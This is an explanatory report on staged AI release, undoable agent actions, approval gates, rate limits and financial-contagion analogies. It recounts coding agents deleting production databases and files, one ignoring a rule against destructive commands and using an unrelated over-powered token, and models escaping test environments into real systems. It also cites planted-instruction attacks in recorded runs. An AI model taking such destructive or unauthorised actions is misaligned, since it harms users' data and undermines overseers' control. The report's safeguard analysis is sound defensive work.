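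Harms that take time to appear are worse if the number of users grows in the meantime. If an operator starts with 1,000 users and doubles the number every two weeks, a harm that takes twelve weeks to appear will go unnoticed until the system has 64,000 users. The operator could instead hold the number at 1,000 for those twelve weeks, or add users more slowly while watching the first thousand closely.

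### Practice at AI companies

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It published only the smallest of four versions because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news and spam. It released the others in May, August and November, the last with about twelve times as many parameters as the first. Each stage offered a larger model to the public, rather than the same model to more users. OpenAI could stop before releasing the next size, but it could not recall a version that people had already downloaded.

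OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. By then two young researchers had published their own version of the full-sized model. Nine months without serious trouble showed little about later models, because GPT-2 was too weak to do most of the things that worry people today.

In 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. At first, it gave the model only to selected organisations that could use it to repair their own systems. This gave defenders a head start, much like the extra time for repairs in Koh and Sanguanmoo's extended model. It also gave some of the benefits early to the people best placed to prevent the harm.

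In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced several further delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company had also limited its own staff's use of one such model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Both delays require a condition to be met before a model moves to the next stage, but outsiders can't judge whether it has been met unless Anthropic publishes the standard it requires.

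Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company describes this as an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow longer. The wait adds an internal stage between finishing a model and letting it help build its successor. Staff have two weeks to find any hidden fault before it can affect the next model, though faults that take longer to show will get through.

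A 14-day wait would probably slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about 37 days. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the same wait, if kept up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is only weak confirmation.

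Anthropic also postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks the modeling behind that figure slightly understates the delay. But Lotz reports that the main purpose was to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Six weeks of security work could prevent an irreversible theft of the weights, even if the postponement hardly changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

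### Objections to going slowly

Early users may be a poor guide to later ones. A retailer's staff know how its refunds work, and trusted testers usually mean well. Criminals may wait for the full release before trying anything. Choosing customers at random is better than asking for volunteers, but it may still include too few people from rare groups. If one group accounts for 1 in 10,000 uses, the retailer's 1.5 million uses at the third step include only about 150 from that group. Even if none of those 150 fail, the agent could still fail that group one time in 50. The retailer would have to deliberately recruit more people from the group.

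Some failures appear only when nearly everyone uses a system. For example, a market may absorb the shared mistakes of 5% of traders using the same AI model, but could crash if most traders used it. Small stages can't reproduce these failures, though simulations can help operators decide where to look for them. Increasing use gradually still helps, because the operator may see early signs when 25% or 50% of users have the system.

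A company that waits risks losing its lead over competitors. According to Lotz, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes another estimate from the same essay, that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei proposes that the law should require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model to improve its successors. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a 126-day delay. That delay could use up between a third and two-thirds of the American lead if Chinese companies did not wait too.

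How much harm a company prevents by delaying a release depends on who would suffer it. A retailer that waits still protects its own customers from a faulty agent, even if a competitor launches one. But if the harm would fall on everybody and a rival would release an equally dangerous system anyway, one company's delay may prevent very little. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped.

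Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but wants it to go slowly enough for people to manage the risks. He also hopes competitors will copy good practices, partly because job candidates favour companies that have them. Lifland doubts a slowdown within the United States would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an international agreement. Shorter waits could still help people practise the procedure and find out whether anyone can enforce it.

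Delay also withholds benefits, and some of those losses are irreversible, as when a patient dies while a useful diagnostic system is still in testing. In the example at the start, waiting gives up 2 out of a possible gain of 10, and it would remain the better choice until that loss reached about 8.7. If the chance of harm were below about 2%, with the same gains and losses, launching immediately would be better. An operator can reduce the losses from waiting by giving early access to the people who need the system most, provided that they understand the risk and someone watches the results closely.

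Internal use can do serious harm before any customer uses the system. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to its own models and says its engineers now ship, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Withdrawing a model would not remove faulty code it had already added to other systems. CyberScoop reports that in the summer of 2026, models from several companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, escaped internal testing environments and in some cases broke into real systems.

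A developer of such models therefore needs stages within the first step. It can start by running the model on isolated machines with no internet access, let a small group of staff use it on work that others check, and only later connect it to the company's code and training systems. The statistics help less here, because a few hundred staff cannot quickly produce millions of varied uses, and one successful escape may be too many. The developer has to rely more on limiting what the model can reach and keeping its actions reversible.

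## Making an agent's actions undoable

An operator can make many of an agent's actions undoable by keeping copies of whatever the agent changes and delaying any permanent action. In 2026, three people publicly described agents deleting their data. Two got it back because the agent had not deleted every copy. The third apparently had no other up-to-date copy.

### Three deletions

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane describes how a coding agent deleted his company's live database on Friday 24 April. Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent, which ran in Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the company's systems when it found a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that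 hosted the data. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token for managing web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete any volume. A single request deleted the live database and its backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than thirty hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover anything. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from card payments, calendars and emails.

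Railway later recovered PocketOS's database with all of its data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a post of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, attributes the news to both companies. The harm was therefore limited to a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers. Some accounts omit the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists "significant data loss".

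Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway restored. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never set up their own. He says the deletion made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, so they may still have existed. Either way, PocketOS could not have restored the data without Railway's staff.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes the second deletion, which happened on 26 February at DataTalks.Club, an online course platform. Its owner, alexeyondata, was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems according to a file listing what already exists. That file was on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates. The owner stopped it and told the agent to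 delete the duplicates. Partway through, the agent switched to a command that removes everything listed in the file. It had already unpacked the old file, which listed the live platform, so the command deleted the platform too.

The command destroyed two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots. To get a faster answer, the owner upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to the platform's cloud bill. Staff at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, found a snapshot that the owner could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

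In September, a developer reported losing 48,218 files in 103 seconds. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest figures. The developer had asked Claude Code to refresh a test copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script could not do this, so the agent wrote one that first deleted the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted its files as well as the 7,332 in the old copy.

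The developer's version history was in a folder inside the same project, and the script damaged it. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the version-control program could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the history unrecoverable, and none of these reports mentions any recovery of the files. All of them are based on the developer's own Reddit post, which has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed the figures.

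The agent reported its mistake as soon as the script finished, so the detection lag was under two minutes, but nothing was left to restore. InternetUA adds that the agent had already completed ten repair jobs for the developer without trouble. Ten consecutive successes are still compatible with a failure rate of one in four, by the calculation used for staged releases.

### One task, with an undo for each step

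A theatre has to move its Saturday afternoon performance to Sunday. It asks an agent to move the 240 bookings, correct the website, take the old performance off sale, refund each customer's £3 booking fee as an apology, and email everyone. The agent mistakenly starts work on the evening performance, which also has 240 bookings.

The booking system must finish taking a snapshot of the 240 affected records before it lets the agent change any bookings, and it must refuse the change if the snapshot fails. To undo the change, staff write the saved records back. Copying only these records is better than copying the whole database, because staff can restore them without wiping out tickets other people have bought in the meantime.

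The website's version history records each edit as a new version, with its author and time, and keeps the earlier ones, so staff can restore any of them. The agent should be able to add versions but not delete or rewrite them. A history kept in a folder that the agent can delete, like the Windows developer's, gives no protection if the agent deletes that folder.

With soft deletion, when the agent removes the Saturday evening performance, the system hides it, and a separate process erases it after a waiting period. The deletion can be reversed until that period ends. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the agent at PocketOS used Railway's programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since given the interface the same 48-hour delay. With that delay, Crane's message after ten minutes would have come well before the data was erased.

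Forty-eight hours may be too short in other cases. If an agent deletes something at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the wait ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, and staff who return on Monday can't restore it. The wait should be longer than the longest stretch in which nobody is likely to look, which for most offices means at least a week, and more over holidays. Longer waits need more storage and conflict with customers' requests to erase their personal data, so those requests may need a shorter wait.

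The agent's emails wait in a queue for 30 minutes before they go out. No outsider has seen them yet, so staff can cancel them completely. This works only if someone checks the queue during those 30 minutes, even when the agent writes emails at 3 a.m.

The refunds need a compensating action, because the theatre cannot simply charge 240 cards again. It can write off the £720 (240 × £3) and pay the same amount to the afternoon customers who should have received it. The theatre can afford that, but refunding whole £25 tickets would have cost £6,000, so a cap on refunds per task is useful too.

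Each night a separate program copies all the bookings to another storage company, using an account that the agent has no password for. This backup covers mistakes that get past the other safeguards, including deleting the booking system and all its snapshots. It is a last resort, because restoring it would lose every booking made since the last copy. Copying every hour would cut the possible loss from a day's bookings to an hour's.

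Backups need testing, since a copy that nobody can restore is useless. After getting the course platform back, alexeyondata set up a daily test. The cloud service makes a backup at 2 a.m., and at 3 a.m. a program builds a new database from it and runs a simple query to check that it works. The program then stops the new database, so that it incurs only storage charges, and deletes the previous day's copy. This leaves a recent, tested copy each morning that could replace the live database if it failed.

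Nobody can recall the emails once they leave the queue, so the theatre requires a person to approve them first. The agent asks the box-office manager to approve this action: "Email 240 people that Saturday's 7.30 p.m. performance has moved to Sunday." The manager sees the wrong time, cancels the emails, restores the bookings and the web page, and puts the performance back on sale. The theatre loses only the £720 in refunds, which it could also have saved by requiring the same approval for them.

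The order of the steps made this repair possible. If the agent had emailed everyone first, restoring the records would not have brought back people who had already made other plans for Saturday evening. An agent should do the reversible parts of a task first and leave the permanent ones until someone has seen the results. Unlike most protections, this adds almost no work.

### Rating actions in advance

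The theatre's agent can do only five things, but an agent with hundreds of tools needs a rule for deciding which actions to allow, which need a copy made first and which to hold for approval. In a preprint from November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes, R0 to R4. They rated 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to other software.

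| Class | What it covers | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reading, with no change to anything | 333 |
| R1 | Changes that someone can restore exactly | 31 |
| R2 | Changes that someone can offset, leaving a limited and acceptable difference | 18 |
| R3 | Changes that are harder to recover from, such as destructive actions inside a closed system | 39 |
| R4 | Disclosure to outsiders, or destruction that leaves nothing to recover from | 115 |

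Most of the tools can only read. Of the 203 that can change something, 57% are in R4. That percentage is a share of the tools available and doesn't measure how often agents use them.

A tool's class can depend on what the agent asks it to do. A database tool may read one record or delete a whole table, so the classifier starts from the tool's worst effect and lowers the class only when the request matches a narrow, known form. It treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4. The class can also depend on earlier steps. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data outside moves up to R4 unless the destination is on an approved list.

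An action is rated R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration, which an operator can sometimes ensure by saving the earlier state first. An edit to a private file may be unrecoverable if no copy was kept, but it is easy to reverse after a confirmed snapshot. A disclosure remains R4 even if the operator took a snapshot.

The ratings are uncertain. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Only 75 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 of the registry's R1 tools, but Sufi's review put only two tools in R1, partly because it made different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. An AI model proposed most of the review's ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the review was not an independent check. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat the match rate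 as a measure of accuracy. Still, operators would be wise to test R1 labels on their own systems.

In their experiments, undoing a change to a database could erase a colleague's later work, just as restoring a saved file did. In one case, the agent created a table and another user then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table, including that row. A check that only compared the database before the agent acted with the database after the undo would have rated the undo perfect, because the two were identical.

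Two other methods did better on files. One restores the snapshot only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The other compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removes the agent's changes and keeps everyone else's. Merging worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and it left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. PocketOS probably faced the same problem on a larger scale, because its customers had worked from the three-month-old copy for a weekend before the full database came back.

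These tests used small artificial files and databases, with changes made one after another, so they show that an undo can fail in these ways but not how often it does. The classes also depend on a tool working as requested. The script that deleted 48,000 files was supposed to remove only an old test copy, and a classifier that judged it by that purpose could have rated it harmless.

### What the 0.8% figure leaves out

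Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) estimates how often agents do something irreversible. It analyzes 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or sending an email. The calls were picked at random from those that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's API, the service that connects other companies' software to its models. About 0.8% of the calls, or 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, and a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the calls.

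Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to classify the calls. Claude sometimes misclassified calls as having human involvement, so 73% is an upper limit. It could read the conversation leading up to each call, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls into complete sessions, and the ratings do not separate real actions from tests. The share of calls rated irreversible, 0.8%, is so small that modest errors would change it a lot. If 1% of the calls rated reversible were actually irreversible, the true share would be about 1.8%, more than double the published figure.

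Reporting irreversible actions as a share of calls can also make long tasks look safer than they are. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of ten calls would have an 8% chance of including at least one irreversible call, by Shu and Wei's formula. The chance would rise to 33% for 50 calls, 55% for 100 and 98% for 500.

Real calls are not independent, and irreversible ones probably cluster. Take 1,000 tasks of 100 calls each, with 800 irreversible calls among them. If those calls fell at random, about 550 tasks would include at least one. If they were all emails, sent 40 per task, only 20 tasks would. Irreversible calls make up 0.8% of the total in both cases, so an operator has to count them per task in its own records to know how many tasks are affected.

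Most irreversible actions are intentional and harmless, like an ordinary email to a customer. If 1% of them are mistakes, a company whose agents make a million calls a day, 8,000 of them irreversible, would average 80 irreversible mistakes a day, whether or not the calls are independent. This count does not reflect how serious each mistake is, since the deletion at PocketOS was a single call.

Rating calls one at a time can miss an irreversible loss. Deleting an old backup is reversible because the original can be copied again. If the agent deletes the original in a later session, a classifier that treats the backup as still available might rate that call reversible too. A safeguard against this has to track how many copies remain.

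Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where agents mostly edit files that already have a version history. The company expects agents to spread into higher-stakes areas, and the share of irreversible actions could rise as more agents handle payments, customers and medical records. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but 67% of those on the most complex.

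### Leaving the repair to the agent

An agent that could reliably fix its own mistakes would need fewer of these protections. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tested how close agents come to this. They let ten open-weight models attempt simulated tasks in customer service, file handling and personal apps, and saved 129 moments just after a model made an error. Twelve models then continued from those moments with one of four levels of help: none, a notice that something had gone wrong, the location of the error, or guidance on how to repair it.

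To recover fully, a model had to correct the error, leave everything else intact and finish the original task. In the customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the error, follow the company's rules and make no false claims. The best model recovered fully in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with repair guidance.

Those percentages understate what agents can do, because some of the errors had no remedy. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues found a fix for 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 could not be fixed. They could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. On the 18 customer-service errors with a known fix, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 13 when it had guidance. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model, corrected ten of the same 18 but never fully recovered.

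Agents often completed a task without repairing their errors. In the tests with personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, including duplicate payments. These errors are easy to miss because the software usually returns a success message, even when an agent has, for example, turned on roaming for the wrong phone line.

Telling a model about its error often made little difference. In one of the three sets of tests, saying that there was an error, or where it was, changed almost nothing, but repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs on errors with a known fix. Only 37 of the 70 were full recoveries, and in ten runs the model fixed the error and later undid the fix. An alarm alone may not lead the agent to a repair, so operators should write and test an undo procedure for each important action beforehand. If the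 procedure is the same every time, ordinary software can run it without the agent.

Most of the models were open-weight, and many had to continue from another model's error, so stronger agents may do better at correcting their own errors. But in the cases where Dokme and colleagues could establish exactly when correction became impossible, the mistaken action itself made it so. More skill at recovery would not have helped in those cases, only a safeguard that acted before the mistake.

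Improvised repairs can also cause new damage. The agent at DataTalks.Club was cleaning up duplicates from an earlier mistake when it destroyed the live platform. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error. Abdelwahab observes that people who realise they have made a mistake tend to stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to keep going. After a serious error, it is safer to block the agent from deleting anything until a person has looked at the damage.

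### When to ask a person

The simplest protection is to ask a person for approval before every action. Claude Code does this by default, but many users turn the approvals off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose above 40% by 750 sessions.

Anthropic sees this partly as a change in how people supervise. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were watching its work and stepping in. The company argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells the product and gains from less friction, but its argument is reasonable for slow or reversible mistakes. A developer can interrupt an agent that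 is spending half an hour rewriting the wrong files and restore them from the version history, but a deletion that takes nine seconds is too fast for anyone to interrupt.

The number of approval requests determines how much time they take and how carefully people read them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day and a person needs 15 seconds to read each request properly. Approving every call would take more than four hours, and hardly anyone would keep reading carefully for that long. If only the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible needed approval, the person would have eight requests a day to read, which would take two minutes.

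Finding those eight is difficult. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to recorded runs of an agent, their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 8,761 ordinary calls, or more than one call in five. At that rate, the same agent would produce 217 requests a day, which would take 54 minutes to read. Many of the recorded tasks simulated customer service, which involves more lasting changes than programming does, and the system also asked about R2 actions, which are usually easy to offset. A simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce the number of requests.

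In 29 of the recorded runs, planted instructions led the agent to do something harmful, and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while the simpler rule would have asked before 18. The 11 extra requests all came from treating web access as a possible way to leak data. The runs came from a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Nobody knows how a real person would have answered the requests, and a tired reviewer might have approved some of the harmful actions.

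Even a single approval request can fail if the person lacks the right information. On the night of the DataTalks.Club deletion, the owner noticed a suspiciously long list of new systems and stopped the agent. Later, the agent said it would use Terraform's destroy command because that would be cleaner. This sounded logical, and the owner let it continue. The owner would probably have refused a request that read "Delete the live course database and all its snapshots." The software that carries out the deletion should write that description, because the agent may be wrong about what it is about to delete.

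The agent must also be unable to approve its own request. Crane wants confirmation to come by a separate route, such as a text message to a person's phone. Written rules are much weaker. PocketOS's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it deleted the volume anyway. Withholding the power to delete works better than an instruction, provided nobody leaves a more powerful token in a file. Crane says every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones were available but Railway did not make the choice obvious. An operator can check its own tokens by trying to delete an empty test volume with each one.

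Grouping similar actions reduces the number of requests further. The theatre's manager approved 240 emails at once after reading one. This is safe if every email has the same text, but less safe if their contents differ. The clinic's agent had attached the same wrong file to all 300 appointment reminders, so anyone who opened one would have seen the problem. If only three of the 300 had been wrong, a receptionist who opened three at random would have had about a 3% chance of finding one. A program could have compared the name in each of the 300 attachments with the recipient's name before the receptionist saw the request.

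## Limiting speed: rate limits, halts and the comparison with financial contagion

A check or an undo procedure needs time to work, and a fast agent may not leave any. The agent that destroyed about 48,000 files in 103 seconds was deleting roughly 466 a second. If the computer had accepted no more than 100 deletions a minute, the agent could have deleted only about 172 files in that time:

100 × 103 ÷ 60 ≈ 172

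A cap like this is a rate limit. Operators can also cap the money or computing power a system uses per minute. A rate limit restricts how fast damage can happen, so an operator can calculate the most it could lose. With the telephone company's six-hour delay, even a limit of 100 deletions a minute would allow 36,000 deletions.

A rate limit therefore only delays the loss if nobody is watching. Even at the limited rate, the script would have deleted all 48,000 files in eight hours. The operator also needs a halt, which stops the system automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, the computer could suspend deletions after the first 500 until a person allows more. Without the rate limit, the script would have reached that threshold in about a second, but stopping there would still have saved 99% of the files. The rate limit matters more when ordinary work involves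 thousands of deletions, because the operator then has to set the halt's threshold much higher.

### What to count and where to count it

The agent deleted the files by running a script, so a limit on its commands might have counted all 48,000 deletions as one, while a limit in the file system would have counted each of them. Even a limit that counts every deletion can fail, because a single deletion can do all the damage. PocketOS lost its database to one request, which a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed. For payments, an operator should cap the total amount as well as the number, because a limit on the number alone treats a £25,000 refund the same as a £3 one.

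Ordinary work comes in bursts, and a limit that ignores this will keep interrupting it. Many systems use an allowance that refills over time, which engineers call a token bucket. If the agent starts with b actions in hand and regains r a minute, the most it can do in t minutes is:

b + r × t

With an allowance of 50 deletions that refills at 10 a minute, the agent could have deleted about 67 files in 103 seconds. A counter that resets every minute is easier to build, but with a limit of 100 deletions a minute, an agent could make 100 in the last second of one minute and another 100 in the first second of the next.

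The limit should depend on how much the operator can repair. Staff at the housing office could correct 60 wrongly stopped payments a day, so the office could have let its system stop no more than 60 a day. The backlog would then never have grown, if staff found the mistakes. If that limit is too low for the normal workload, the office needs more staff or a more accurate system, because raising the limit would bring the backlog back.

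Rate limits on individual agents can still allow a high combined rate. If a company runs 1,000 agents and allows each 100 deletions a minute, together they can make 100,000 deletions a minute. An attacker can exploit this by spreading the work over many agents that each stay below their limit. The company can close this gap with a second limit on the whole fleet. A database's owner can also cap the rate of deletions from all sources combined, which works even when the agents belong to different companies or conceal who runs them. But one overactive agent could then use up the shared allowance, so individual limits are still useful.

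An agent must not be able to change or bypass its own limit. The safest place to enforce the limit is the last point before an action takes effect, because an error can arise anywhere earlier.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges, traded out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The router used fixed rules rather than a trained model. The account below comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) findings, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

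The fault lay in a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and never retested Power Peg without it. In July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on its eight servers, a few at a time. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. Installing the code in stages could not reveal the mistake, because orders that used the switch began only on 1 August.

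From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began trading and, without its counter, didn't stop. It and the servers that later joined it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake.

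Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened. The account holding it had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. At the average rate of about $2.5 million a second, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy.

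Engineers looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began making the same error as the eighth. The SEC found that this worsened the problem, though it gave no figure for the extra loss.

If the losses had built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $10 million a minute. A halt after one minute would have saved most of the $460 million and let the engineers investigate while trading was stopped. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so it knew how to build them. It also had controls against wrong orders in the systems that fed the router, but these could not catch an error that began inside the router.

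The SEC also suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A similar check would suit AI agents well. An agent moving 240 theatre bookings has no reason to send a 241st email, even if its rate limit allows thousands.

### How failure passes between firms

Knight's trades moved the prices of dozens of shares, but the damage to other traders was limited. In a financial crisis, one firm's failure can bring down others. A bank that has lent to the failed firm loses its money, which economists call direct exposure. The failed firm may also have to sell its assets quickly, which lowers the value of the same assets at other banks, including banks that lent it nothing. People may also withdraw money from a healthy bank because they expect others to do so. During the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, depositors asked for more than $40 billion in a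 single day (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*).

Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, modelled direct exposure with a simple threshold. Each bank lends equal amounts to several others and gets nothing back from one that defaults. The bank fails when:

φ ≥ K ÷ A

where φ is the share of its borrowers that have defaulted, K is its capital (what it owns minus what it owes) and A is the total it has lent to other banks. In the main simulation, each bank has assets of 100, including 20 in loans to other banks, and capital of 4. The threshold is therefore 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. A bank with four borrowers has lent 5 to each, so a single default ruins it. A bank with eight borrowers has lent 2.5 to each, so it survives one default and fails after two.

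Gai and Kapadia linked 1,000 of these banks at random, made one fail and counted a crisis whenever more than 5% of the banks failed. They repeated this 1,000 times for each average number of links. With three or four borrowers per bank, about 80% of the trials ended in a crisis. With more than eight, there were never more than five crises in 1,000 trials, but every bank failed in each of them. With more links, most banks could absorb one default, but once several banks had failed, the survivors were likely to have lent to more than one of them.

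A record of small shocks that did no harm is weak evidence that the next shock will be harmless. The Bank of England version of *Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) made this point about the financial system's resilience before 2007.

The size of the shock matters too. Suppose ten banks each have capital of 4, and one fails and leaves a loss of 18. If the other nine share the loss equally, each loses 2 and survives. If the banks were instead split into two separate groups of five, only four would share the loss, and each would lose 4.5 and fail. With a loss of 45, nine banks sharing it would lose 5 each and all fail, whereas with two separate groups only four more banks would fail and the other group would be untouched.

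*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that dense links make a financial system more stable when shocks are small, but more fragile once shocks exceed a certain size.

Forced sales can do more damage than direct exposure. In an extension of Gai and Kapadia's model, each failed bank sells all its other assets, and their price falls by 10% when a tenth of the system's holdings of them are for sale. Each bank holds 80 of these assets and has capital of 4, so a 5% price fall wipes out its capital. On those figures, about 50 failed banks would cause the other 950 to fail through the price fall alone.

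Real lending networks are less uniform than the simulated ones. *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025), a review of the research, reports that models fitted to real networks typically produce little contagion through direct exposure. One response it describes is to study those exposures together with the effect of banks holding the same assets.

### The same channels among AI agents

A supermarket chain might use one agent to forecast demand, another to order stock and a third to set prices. If the forecasting agent mistakes a hot weekend for a permanent change in demand, the ordering agent may order far too much ice cream. This is direct exposure, because the ordering agent relies on the forecast as a bank relies on a borrower to repay a loan. A shared database or tool can pass on an error in the same way.

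Agents that never communicate can still harm one another through something they all use, as banks do when forced sales lower prices. If a shared booking service slows down, agents may assume their requests failed and resend them. The extra requests slow the service further, so more agents resend theirs. Agents can also cause a run on a scarce resource, such as delivery slots. If each agent expects the others to take the slots, each has reason to book more than it needs.

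Agents that use the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so they can fail together even if no error spreads from one to another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists from the US Federal Reserve system, treats the shared model as a common exposure and shows that adding more agents does not dilute the risk. Limiting the agents' contact with one another would not help either. An operator could instead use a different model for some of the work, if one is good enough.

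The banking model is misleading in one important respect, because a loss shared among more banks leaves each with a smaller part, whereas an agent that sends the same wrong order to 50 others gives each of them the whole order. Gai and Kapadia point out that in most models of disease, extra contacts only create more ways to spread an infection. Agents that obey every message are more like people catching a disease than banks sharing a loss, so dense links between them may not protect them at all.

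An operator can add a threshold by having an agent act only when two sources agree. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) notes that Gai and Kapadia's rule is essentially the same as one in a model of social behaviour, in which people copy a behaviour once enough of their contacts have adopted it. A threshold among agents carries a similar risk, because two sources that use the same model, or have both read the same wrong message, may agree and both be wrong.

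### Experiments on AI agents in a run

Fu and colleagues built a simulation called FRAIL to find out whether AI agents cause financial failures when nobody tells them to. It has three settings:

- In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank pays from cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal leaves less for the others.
- In debt rollover, eight lenders decide whether to demand repayment when their loans fall due or give the borrower more time. Most of the borrower's assets pay out later.
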